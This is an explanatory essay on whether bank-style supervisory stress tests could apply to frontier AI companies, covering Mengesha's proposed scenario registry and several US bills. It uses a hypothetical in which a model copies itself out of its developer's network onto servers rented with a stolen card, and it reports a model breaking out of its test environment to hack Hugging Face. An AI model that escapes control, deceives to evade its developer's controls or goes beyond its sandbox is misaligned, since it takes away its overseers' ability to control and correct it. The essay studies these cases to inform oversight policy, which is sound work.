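# Stress-testing frontier AI developers and deployers against prescribed severe scenarios

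## What is a supervisory stress test, and what did it do for banks?

A stress test is an exercise in which an organisation must show how it would fare in a specified severe scenario. Banks have long run such exercises for their own purposes. A supervisor is a public body with continuing powers to examine companies and require changes. In a supervisory stress test, it writes the scenario, puts every large bank through it at the same time, and acts on the results. The United States ran the first one in 2009, during a financial crisis. According to *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (Tarullo, 2024), China, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are among the places that now have their own versions. Tarullo oversaw bank regulation at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, from 2009 to 2017.

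Researchers and regulators have proposed similar tests for frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, and for deployers, the organisations that use those models in their own services or operations. A supervisor might tell every developer to suppose that thieves have copied its best model, and then examine what each company would do next. How far the idea applies to AI depends on what made it work for banks.

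### How the test works

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and lenders. When borrowers default, the owners take the loss first, and depositors are safe as long as some capital remains. Supervisors express capital as a percentage of "risk-weighted assets", which are the bank's assets with the safer ones counted at less than full value. The stress test estimates how far that percentage would fall in very bad times.

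The supervisor first sets a scenario that it does not expect to happen. For its 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Banks then hand over detailed data about what they own. By 2013 the Federal Reserve was collecting records on more than 350 million consumer loans, according to its chairman at the time (Bernanke 2013, *Stress Testing Banks*). Statistical models, more than 40 of them that year, use the scenario and the data to project each bank's losses and revenue. The supervisor adds the projected revenue to the bank's capital, subtracts the projected losses, and compares the result with a pass mark. Kathryn Judge writes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that when a bank falls short, the supervisor usually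 makes it build up capital by holding back dividends and share buybacks.

A small example shows the arithmetic. The bank and all its numbers are invented.

| Asset | Amount ($bn) | Counted at | Risk-weighted amount ($bn) | Loss rate in the scenario | Loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 | 5% | 2.0 |
| Business loans | 35 | 100% | 35 | 6% | 2.1 |
| Credit card debt | 5 | 100% | 5 | 18% | 0.9 |
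| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 | | 5.0 |

The owners have put in $6 billion and depositors and lenders the other $94 billion, so the capital ratio is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. Over the two years of the scenario, the bank earns $2 billion before losses, and it had planned to pay $0.8 billion in dividends. It therefore ends with 6 + 2 − 5 − 0.8 = $2.2 billion of capital, a ratio of 3.7%. If the pass mark is 4.5%, it needs $2.7 billion and is $0.5 billion short. Cutting the dividend to $0.3 billion closes the gap. If business loans lose 10% instead of 6%, total losses come to $6.4 billion, and the bank ends with $1.6 billion even if it pays no dividend. It would then have to raise the missing $1.1 billion from investors.

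The American test worked roughly like this through the 2010s, when the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's plans for paying its shareholders. Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has instead turned the result into a standing requirement, the "stress capital buffer". *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes this buffer as the projected fall in the bank's ratio plus a year of planned dividends, held on top of the basic minimum. In the milder version of the scenario, the invented bank's ratio falls from 10% to 5%, excluding dividends. The 5-point fall, about 0.7 points for a year's dividends and the 4.5% minimum add up to about 10.2%, which the bank must hold in ordinary times. It holds 10%, so it would face limits on its payouts until it made up the difference.

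Banks now pass the test by a wide margin. In the 2026 test, 32 banks lost a combined $708 billion on paper, and their overall capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, against a minimum of 4.5%. The drop was smaller than in recent years. It did not immediately change how much capital the banks must hold, because the Federal Reserve had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models.

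### The first American test, 2009

The 2009 test was a response to an emergency. At the end of 2008 the American economy was shrinking at an annual rate of 8%, and in January employers cut more than 700,000 jobs. *Bank Capital, Phase 2* (2018), by Clark, Kabaker and Sachs, who worked on the response at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, reports that the International Monetary Fund and some private analysts thought American financial institutions might lose up to $2 trillion in all. All 19 of the largest banking companies held more capital than the rules required at the end of 2008, many of them much more, but investors did not believe it was enough. Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time, recalls that the banks could not say convincingly how much they stood to lose on mortgages, so investors assumed the worst.

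Supervisors began the test in late February and published the results on 7 May. The method was crude by later standards. Each of the 19 companies estimated its own losses and revenues for 2009 and 2010 under two economic scenarios, the one most forecasters expected and a worse one. Supervisors gave them ranges of loss rates as a guide, such as 21 to 28% on subprime mortgages and 18 to 20% on credit cards in the worse scenario. A bank could depart from these ranges if it had evidence. Bernanke (2009) said in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a conference speech given a few days after the results came out, that more than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks reviewing the submissions. They looked for missing information and over-optimistic assumptions, compared banks holding similar loans, and ran their own models as a check.

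The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated that the 19 companies would lose about $600 billion over two years in the worse case. Their loans would lose 9.1% of their value, a higher rate than American banks had suffered in the 1930s. The supervisors wanted each company to end the scenario with a capital ratio of at least 6% on a broad measure and at least 4% on a narrower one, common equity, which is the money ordinary shareholders stand to lose first. Ten companies fell short by a combined $185 billion, nearly all of it in common equity. Deals the banks had struck since December and better earnings than the scenario assumed covered $110 billion of that. The ten had 30 days to write a plan for the remaining $75 billion and six months to carry it out.

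Supervisors would not ordinarily publish stress test results in the middle of a panic. If they announce that a bank is $10 billion short and cannot supply the money, depositors may bring down the bank the test was meant to protect. Judge argues that this risk makes supervisors reluctant to run any public exercise that might turn up bad news. In 2009 they could run a harsh test because Congress had already voted $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to recapitalise any bank that failed the test and could not find investors. The Treasury firmly committed to provide the capital, and Bernanke said so when he presented the findings.

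By the time of the test, only $250 billion to $300 billion of the headline figure remained unspent, according to Clark and colleagues. They also report that in late 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had privately projected a shortfall across the banks of up to $290 billion if the economy worsened, and up to $684 billion in an extreme case. The remaining funds would have roughly covered the first figure and less than half of the second. One could suspect that officials picked a scenario whose shortfall they could cover, and some people at the time doubted that the test would be severe enough. The best reply is that the official loan loss rate of 9.1% lies between two estimates from outsiders who had no shortfall to cover. An International Monetary Fund estimate implied losses of about 8% under stress, and a large rating agency's came to about 9.5% over two years.

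Nine of the ten banks raised what they needed from private sources. The tenth, the car lender GMAC (now Ally Financial), took government money from the rescue of the car industry. Bernanke, who led the agency that ran the test, later called it "one of the critical turning points in the financial crisis". Most of the detailed accounts also come from people who worked on it. At the same time, the government was guaranteeing new bank debt and the Federal Reserve was lending on an enormous scale, and Tarullo notes that investors were already becoming more hopeful about banks when the results arrived. The test seems to have helped, but it is unclear how much it would have done without the government money behind it. Judge's argument implies that the test would also have been much more lenient without that money.

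### The later record

The Federal Reserve had described the 2009 exercise as a one-off, but Congress liked the outcome enough to require yearly tests in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis.

The change shows most clearly in capital. For 18 of the largest banks, the ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets rose from 5.6% at the end of 2008 to 11.3% at the end of 2012, as their common equity grew by nearly $400 billion. The ratio has stayed near or above that level since. It was 12.8% at the start of the 2026 test, in line with the past decade, according to the background chapter published with the results (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr credits the tests with contributing directly to the rise and to better risk management inside the banks. That is plausible, since a failed test could stop a bank from paying its shareholders, which bank managers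 care about a great deal. But international capital rules also became stricter over the same years, and frightened investors wanted safer banks anyway. There is no group of untested large American banks to compare with, so the tests' own effect is hard to isolate.

More capital is also only a means to the tests' goal of preventing crises or making them milder. The evidence that they achieve this is thin because severe banking crises come decades apart. A quiet ten years would be expected if the tests worked, but also quite likely if they did nothing. When a big shock does arrive, governments intervene, which makes the tests' effect hard to isolate. The large banks came through the pandemic of 2020, for example, but with vast public support for their borrowers and for the markets they trade in.

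In March 2023, two well-known banks failed within days of each other. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, had grown very fast and put much of its customers' money into long-dated bonds. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value, and depositors, most of whom held more than the government insured, rushed to withdraw. The Federal Reserve had not yet stress-tested the bank, because under rules it loosened in 2019, the first test would have come in 2024. The failure is therefore evidence against the decision about which banks to test more than against stress testing itself.

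However, the test would probably have missed Silicon Valley Bank's problem. In the scenarios of those years, a recession drove interest rates down, as recessions usually do. Falling rates make bonds worth more, so the bank's bonds would have gained value in the test. In the 2026 scenario, the ten-year interest rate still falls by 1.8 percentage points, and the Federal Reserve's models project gains on some banks' bonds as a result. Tarullo considers reliance on a single severe scenario one of the main technical weaknesses of the American regime. The Federal Reserve has since run additional exploratory scenarios, including one that combines inflation with recession, but it does not use them to set capital requirements.

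Credit Suisse, the second bank, was far larger and had a years-long record of scandals and poor investments. It met its capital requirements until the week the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS. But it had lost its customers' trust and then their deposits, which a capital test is poorly suited to detect. In 2009, Bernanke had listed liquidity (having cash when people ask for it) and reputation among the risks that the first test left out. The episode can also be read more favorably, since the sale was orderly, shareholders and some bondholders took heavy losses, and the failure did not spread, perhaps because other banks had plenty of capital. But the Swiss state also supported the sale with guarantees, and the American government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, including those over the insured limit. Nobody can say how the rest of the system would have done without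 that help.

### Why the supervisor's independence matters

A bank facing a stress test would prefer a mild scenario and a model that predicts small losses, so whoever runs the test must be able to give the bank a result it dislikes. Before 2008, the closest thing to an outside assessment of mortgage securities came from credit rating agencies. The banks that assembled the securities paid for the ratings and could switch agencies if they disliked them. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Anyone who proposes that AI developers hire their own evaluators has to explain why the same thing would not happen again.

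*Statement by Chairman Ben S. Bernanke* (Bernanke, 2009) emphasizes that the three agencies that ran the 2009 test were independent. The Federal Reserve does not depend on Congress for a yearly budget, its governors serve long terms, and its examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books. It could begin the test within weeks, under powers it already had.

European stress tests offer a rough comparison between less and more independent testers. The first tests across the European Union, in 2010 and 2011, relied heavily on national authorities, each of which had its own country's banks to consider. Two large Irish banks passed in July 2010, but by November Ireland needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and was being broken up by October. In 2014 the European Central Bank led a much tougher exercise, which investors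 took far more seriously. The central bank's independence might explain the difference, but so might the teams it sent to check the banks' loan books first, its upcoming role as their supervisor, or the permanent rescue fund the euro area had set up by then. Barr says the pre-crisis American tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became formulaic, which also suggests that independence matters but doesn't prove it.

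Independence also weakens over time. Tarullo describes banks lobbying hard for predictable results and a central bank that itself prefers routine, and he expects capital requirements to shift with the party in the White House as the Federal Reserve's leadership changes. In December 2024 the banks' trade associations sued, arguing that the Federal Reserve should publish drafts of its models and scenarios for comment. The Federal Reserve proposed to do so, and *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 its board voted 6–1 to invite comments every year and to average each bank's results over two years. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Barr cast the vote against and that the averaging starts in 2028. Barr had warned a year earlier that banks will object to the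 parts of a model that raise their requirements and keep quiet about the parts that understate risk. If the Federal Reserve accepts some of these objections each year, the test will become easier over time.

The banks have a fair claim to know whether the supervisor's model is any good, because it determines how much they may pay their shareholders. A supervisor needs enough independence to resist the banks, but it also needs some outside check on its own mistakes. The American system has moved back and forth between these two needs for fifteen years.

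### What there would be to test at an AI company

Judge's account of bank tests is one of eight case studies that Microsoft gathered from outside experts, on fields ranging from aircraft to medicines, to see what AI could learn from them. Microsoft has a stake in the subject because it sells AI and would be among the companies facing any test. Its summary, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, contrasts strict testing before release, as for aircraft and drugs, with more adaptive arrangements, where a test may serve to produce information about risk rather than mainly to trigger enforcement. The summary places bank stress tests in the adaptive group. That fits the Federal Reserve's extra scenarios fairly well but fits the main American test poorly, since a bad result there raises a bank's capital requirement under a set formula.

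Microsoft also urges testers to examine whole AI systems, including the software and safeguards around a model, as well as models themselves. Bank supervisors test something broader still. They examine whether a whole bank would survive if a great many mortgages went bad at once, rather than whether a given mortgage was a good idea. An equivalent test for AI would examine the whole company.

A supervisor could then test at least four things. The first is the model itself, including what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. The second is the security of the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, since anyone who copies them can run it. The supervisor could describe a capable group of thieves and require the company to show that it would stop them. The third is the company's response to an incident. If a model used by millions turned out to be helping people break into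 hospitals' computers, the supervisor could ask who would notice, who has the authority to switch it off, and how long that would take on a holiday weekend. The fourth is the company's finances. The scenario might be a huge court judgment or a sudden loss of customers, and the concern is that deployers would be stranded if the service stopped.

People usually use "AI testing" to mean testing a model, and two kinds of test are common. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance by giving it a set of security flaws and counting how many it manages to exploit. In red-teaming, people are paid to make a system fail, for instance by persuading a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. Suppose someone steals a model's weights. A capability evaluation would tell a supervisor how much damage the model could do in the wrong hands. Red-teamers might show that its refusals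 are easy to remove or, if the company let them attack its network, that the theft was possible. But a developer could know its model's abilities precisely and still have no plan for responding to a theft. A stress test would assume the theft had happened and examine whether the company would detect it, whom it would warn, and what it could still do to limit the harm.

Stress tests partly overlap with red-teaming and capability evaluations. A mock attack on a company's network is red-teaming, and it becomes part of a stress test when a supervisor sets the attackers' skill level in advance and applies the same level to every developer. Capability results also inform the scenarios, because rehearsing the theft of a model that couldn't hurt anyone is of little use.

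Only part of the bank method carries over to AI companies, because most measures of their readiness have no common unit. A bad mortgage, a trading loss and a defaulted credit card are all measured in dollars, as is the capital that must absorb them, so one line of arithmetic was enough to decide whether the invented bank passed. For an AI company, it is useful to know that detecting an intrusion takes six hours, that two people have authority to shut down a model, and that safeguards fail 3% of the time, but these figures can't be added together. Finances are the exception. A supervisor could already apply something very like the bank test to a developer's cash and debts, though the result would show whether the company would stay in business and say little about whether the public would be safe.

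Banks also have loss models based on experience. In 2009, supervisors could compare their 9.1% loss rate with records going back to 1920, and the Federal Reserve bases its scenarios on the severe recessions since the Second World War. Nobody has comparable records for stolen frontier models or for AI systems acting outside human direction. A supervisor could still write a scenario for such an event, but would have much more trouble estimating how likely it is, or how much worse the outcome would be if the company took a day longer to respond.

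None of this rules out a test, and the bank record gives some reason to think so. In the first bank stress test, supervisors had no independent models good enough to use alone, and they started from the banks' own estimates. For most of the 2010s, the American regime also included a review that did not depend on a final number. Examiners judged whether each bank understood its own exposures and planned sensibly for bad times, and the Federal Reserve could block a bank's payouts on that ground alone. This part would be much easier to apply to an AI company. But banks attacked it as subjective, and in 2020 the Federal Reserve dropped it as a ground for objection and left such judgements to ordinary supervision. An AI supervisor would have little except judgement to work with at first, and could expect the same complaint from the start.

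## Would AI developers have to show how they would respond to a set scenario?

The most detailed plan for putting prescribed scenarios to AI developers is an academic proposal, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), by Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam. It starts from the safety policies that developers already publish, which list the dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. The policies give far less detail on what the company would do after a safeguard failed, and less still on what it would need from cloud companies, government agencies or rival developers. The company would be discussing many of those needs with these organisations for the first time during the crisis.

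Several ambitious AI bills that American lawmakers have written in 2026 would mostly have evaluators test models and auditors check companies' policies. In the EU, providers write risk scenarios for their own models rather than respond to one set by a supervisor.

### How the registry would work

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios and the harm each could cause. The library would include technical failures, security breaches, economic or social shocks, and scenarios that cut across these categories. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and set the standards for judging responses, because companies might try to narrow the library to events they can handle and officials might try to widen it to extend their own powers.

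Everyone who would have to act in a scenario would then file a plan for it, including developers, cloud providers that rent out the computers models run on, operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and government agencies. Each plan would be an "if-then" commitment that names the event that would trigger action, the action, and the people and money available for it. The authority would require a standard format so that it could compare plans, and would time-stamp each one so that nobody could later claim to have promised something else.

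The authority would compare the plans it collects to find jobs that nobody has taken on, jobs that two organisations both expect to do, and plans that would interfere with each other. It would then suggest changes. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. Anyone might be able to read the library, but only the authority and the organisations concerned would see the plans. Bank stress tests involve little comparison of this kind, because the Federal Reserve works out each bank's losses separately and no bank has to know what its competitors would do.

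Unlike the bank test, the registry can work without a record of past losses. Two companies can completely disagree about how likely a model is to be stolen and still tell each other how they would respond if it happened. Mengesha draws on robust decision making, in which planners look for actions that work across hundreds of possible futures instead of relying on a forecast.

He wants the plans to have consequences. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computers or the right to bid for government contracts. They might also put up a bond and lose it if they did nothing when their declared trigger occurred. The authority would keep updating each organisation's score, which would help decide how closely auditors examined the organisation and how much capital it had to hold.

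A first version could do without most of this. Mengesha thinks it would be enough to start with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises. He adds that openness might improve coordination a good deal even without legal force. He points to similar, older arrangements. The International Health Regulations require countries to report possible health emergencies within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents, so they need not argue about terms during one. But these regimes took decades to build, and Mengesha concedes that AI incidents are harder to classify than reactor accidents or outbreaks. Countries have also been slower to develop the ability to carry out the health regulations than to commit to them. He takes that as a reason to start early, but it also suggests that an organisation can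 file a plan long before it could carry it out.

### A sample filing

In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's network but then fails to make itself more capable. He argues that current safety policies have no trigger for such a case because they sort dangers into separate categories. The escape sounds like an emergency, but the model is no more capable than before and may not have hurt anyone.

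Suppose the library contains this version of the scenario. On a Saturday morning, a developer discovers that a copy of its best model is running on servers that somebody, perhaps the model itself, rented with a stolen credit card. The copy has tried and failed to train a better successor. Nobody knows whether it has made more copies. Below are invented examples of the plans that the developer and the cloud provider have filed.

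| | Developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| If | There is good evidence that a copy of the weights is running outside the company's network | A developer or an agency reports a stolen model on the provider's servers |
| Then | Tell the cloud provider within two hours, and ask it to leave the servers running for 48 hours while investigators watch for contact with other copies | Shut down the servers and erase their disks within one hour, as with any malicious software |
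| With | Eight investigators on call and $10 million for outside help | A round-the-clock team that can close any customer's account |

Each plan is sensible on its own, but together they fail within three hours. The developer finds the copy at nine and calls the cloud provider by eleven. By noon, the provider has erased the only record of where other copies might have gone. If a second copy is running at another company, the investigators no longer know where to look. A developer that expected this might delay the call, which would be worse.

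The cloud provider also has a point, because leaving a stolen model connected to the internet for two days puts its other customers at risk, and it might have to answer in court for whatever the model did in that time. An official comparing the two filings could propose that the provider immediately cut the servers off from the internet, copy their disks and memory, and only then shut them down. The investigators would lose the chance to watch the model communicate, but they would keep the evidence. This compromise would have to be in place before Saturday, even if neither company is fully happy with it.

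To find other copies, somebody also has to search servers that other customers are renting. In its filing, the developer assumes that cloud providers will do this, but the cloud provider's plan doesn't mention it. The provider would quite possibly refuse without a court order. If no government agency has filed a plan for getting one at a weekend, a search that needs an order will have to wait until Monday.

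The bond is harder to design than the comparison. Suppose the developer has staked $50 million on making that call within two hours of "good evidence". An odd log entry on Friday night might count as good evidence, or the company might argue that nothing counted until its engineers confirmed a match on Sunday. A company with money at stake will write the latest and narrowest trigger that the authority accepts. Because companies would forfeit money for breaking promises, they would also have a reason to promise little. Mengesha's quality scores would counter this by rewarding ambitious plans, but they would depend heavily on the people doing the scoring. He also expects some organisations to file detailed plans that they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out.

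### Do companies spend too little on response?

Mengesha argues that companies will not build enough of this capacity unprompted. To respond well to an incident, a company may have to slow its work, narrow a release or pay people to stand by, while the benefit is spread across the whole of society.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an incident that does $20 billion of harm, and the developer would bear $1 billion of that through lawsuits and lost customers. A standing response team costs $30 million a year and would reduce the harm by 40%. For society, the team is worth 1% × 40% × $20 billion, or $80 million a year, far more than it costs. For the developer, it is worth only 1% × 40% × $1 billion, or $4 million a year, so the developer doesn't hire it. If the courts made the developer pay for half of the harm, the team would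 be worth $40 million a year to the developer, which would then hire it.

This argument is standard economics and probably right, but its strength depends on how much of the harm falls on the company. A developer whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable asset, so it has strong reasons of its own to detect a theft quickly, but much weaker reasons to help a cloud provider search for copies or to warn a competitor. The argument is therefore stronger for coordinating with other companies than for response in general.

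The explanation about public benefits also implies that developers would neglect prevention, since the benefits of preventing a disaster are spread just as widely as the benefits of responding to one. But Mengesha's own complaint is that developers put nearly all their effort into prevention. He suggests that companies like to keep their intentions vague because vagueness helps them negotiate with regulators and competitors, while a written trigger takes choices away from managers. A company can also do most of its prevention alone, and prevention is what regulators have asked for. These explanations seem better than the one about public benefits.

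Mengesha also cites laboratory games about climate change, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know how much money was needed. These games support a registry less than they seem to, because a registry would tell companies what other organisations intend to do but would not reduce uncertainty about where the danger point lies.

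Fear of competition law may also be part of what keeps developers from planning together. In July 2026, senators and representatives from both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would let developers share more information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). If that fear is a factor, permission to coordinate would be a cheaper remedy than bonds. The small number of developers also makes agreement easier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Agreement would be much harder if it had to include all the cloud providers, grid operators and agencies in a full registry.

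### What American laws and bills would test

A legal requirement can test a developer's model, its paperwork or its performance in a scenario. Existing American law mainly tests the paperwork. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to serious incidents, and to report such incidents to the state. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice, Ziosi (2026) explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies power to check it. New York and Illinois have followed with similar legal frameworks.

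A California developer has to say how it would respond to incidents in general, but nobody gives it a specific one to respond to. It might not have to report the Saturday escape. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with an early federal draft, notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property. The definitions also cover a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, so the developer might have to file a report if the model had used deception to escape. Ziosi lists getting enough information about serious incidents among the problems California still has to work on.

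Congress has three main bills before it, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place more duties on larger companies. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years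 would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. Those that have spent at least $10 billion on AI and have more than $5 billion of revenue would also have to hire a "verification organisation", a private firm licensed by the government. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards are adequate. The developer would have 14 days to respond to each report, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the response is adequate.

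This is more than a paperwork check, because the verifier has access to records, systems and staff and must judge whether the safeguards suffice. But the bill sets an odd standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. Read literally, this standard could allow a developer with a very useful model to have weaker safeguards than a developer with a mediocre one.

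The July text treats the Saturday escape more strictly than California's law does. It counts any unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not someone gets hurt. The developer must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the copying has happened, which in this scenario means by Tuesday. A report on Tuesday would help officials learn from the incident, but it would come too late to prevent the conflict between the two companies' plans, which began before lunchtime on Saturday.

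The bill's provisions on audits and assessments do not prescribe a scenario. However, the Commerce official in charge would set the minimum requirements for assessments and could order an extra assessment at any time. The official could therefore apparently require every verifier to put the same stolen-model scenario to every very large developer, without another vote in Congress.

The bill has changed since July. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add language on containing models, after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July text would have overridden state laws immediately, while the market in verifiers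 would take years to develop, and that it let developers decide whether to release dangerous models. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and lets the government block models, but has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on, although Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would set up a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent verifiers do the testing. The system would mainly test the model, which makes it closer to new drug approval than to a bank stress test.

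Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before developers used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and require a given level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. In the invented example above, this liability would raise the company's share of the $20 billion, and might do more to make it hire a response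 team than any requirement to write a plan. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

A narrower bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran does concern response. It would require developers to have a guaranteed way to shut a model down, and Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported the idea. A supervisor could test this directly by telling a company to shut a model down and timing it. But a switch in the developer's data centre would not stop the copy on the rented servers.

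### Resident examiners and the companies' own proposals

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a blueprint for federal regulation that resembles American bank supervision more closely than any of the bills do. The group illustrates it in *The Frontier Scenario* with a fictional developer called Unicorn AI. In the scenario, a team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works permanently in Unicorn's offices, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. The examiners can read internal test results and find out who raised a concern with whom. Because they are there every day, they notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly takes two.

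A separate federal team tests each new model. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using one internally, and the evaluators have 30 days to examine a version without its safeguards. In the story, they find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn's own tests had shown. The lead examiner sends a letter, and Unicorn has seven days to propose a remedy. Internal use stops in the meantime because Unicorn's published framework requires it. Unicorn also reports every quarter how much of its research it has automated, and the examiners write their own estimate as a check.

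Under this arrangement, examiners test the model and observe how the company performs, but only in ordinary times. Unicorn has no disaster during its fictional year, and loss of control comes up just once, as an example of when the government might need its emergency powers. A year in which someone stole the model would have tested the blueprint better, because the blueprint would have had to specify what the examiners do on the Saturday. Still, people who already know the company's staff and systems would be well placed to run a scenario, and could ask the person named in the plan to show them the switch.

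The companies' proposals are closer to SB 53. Anthropic proposed a transparency framework in 2025 under which developers would disclose their safety policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI already have policies with a kind of trigger, which requires the company to add safeguards or hold a model back when it reaches a certain level of capability. Mengesha approves of the form but notes that the triggers are internal to each company. He also points out that Anthropic provides for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. That is an if-then commitment, but it loosens protection in response to another developer's behaviour and does nothing to limit harm after an incident.

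OpenAI has proposed a federal system that combines evaluations, audits, conditions on government purchasing and legal liability for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the evaluation requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. It also finds that OpenAI states a single principle on liability without a workable standard, even though liability is supposed to give the other duties their force.

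| Law or proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | What it mainly tests | Nearest thing to a set scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Paperwork | A published account of how the company responds to incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it | Paperwork, plus a verifier's judgement of the company's safeguards | Commerce could apparently add one to the assessments |
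| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | The model and the company's safeguards, through independent verifiers | Government power to block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | The model | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The model | Evaluators inside the company, who could run one |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | Proposal | The model, and the company's conduct in ordinary times | Resident examiners, who could run one |
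| Anthropic's 2025 framework | Proposal | Paperwork | Triggers that each company sets for itself |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | The model and paperwork | Liability after severe harm |
| Mengesha's registry | Academic proposal | Paperwork at first; performance if drills follow | Prescribed scenarios for everyone involved |

A plan filed with the registry is still a document, even when it answers a prescribed scenario. Officials start to test performance when they call the number in the plan and see who answers. The last row reflects this distinction, though it may seem harsh on Mengesha.

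### Capital rules and private examiners

Mengesha's suggestion that a poor score should raise a company's capital requirement comes from banking, and there is a decent argument for it. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which must pay half of a $20 billion disaster, owns only $3 billion. The response team would cut the harm to $12 billion and the company's half from $10 billion to $6 billion. But the company can pay only $3 billion in either case, so it has no financial reason to hire the team. Requiring it to hold $10 billion would restore the incentive and also leave money for the victims. The richest developers might already be able to pay that much, so the rule would matter more for smaller ones and for worse disasters.

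However, capital would not contain this kind of disaster the way it contains a bank's losses, because it would pay compensation while the copied model kept running. Nobody knows how much capital would be enough, either. Basing a requirement of billions of dollars on a panel's opinion of a response plan would invite the same disputes that banks have had with the Federal Reserve, with much less data to settle them.

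Self-regulation has the opposite appeal, because the industry already has the expertise, but few people in this debate still argue for it in a pure form. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a long list of other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government rather than AI companies, and for compulsory, independent audits. The open question is whether the examiners should be private firms or public employees. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. FRONTIER and MONITOR also rely on outside firms.

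Private verifiers have the same weakness as credit rating agencies, because each company picks and pays its own examiner. The July FRONTIER text appears to address this by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry and letting the government revoke their licences if models they had approved proved unsafe. But people harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A firm that verifies frontier developers also has only about five possible customers, so losing one might cut its business by a fifth. In discussing OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with so few labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing.

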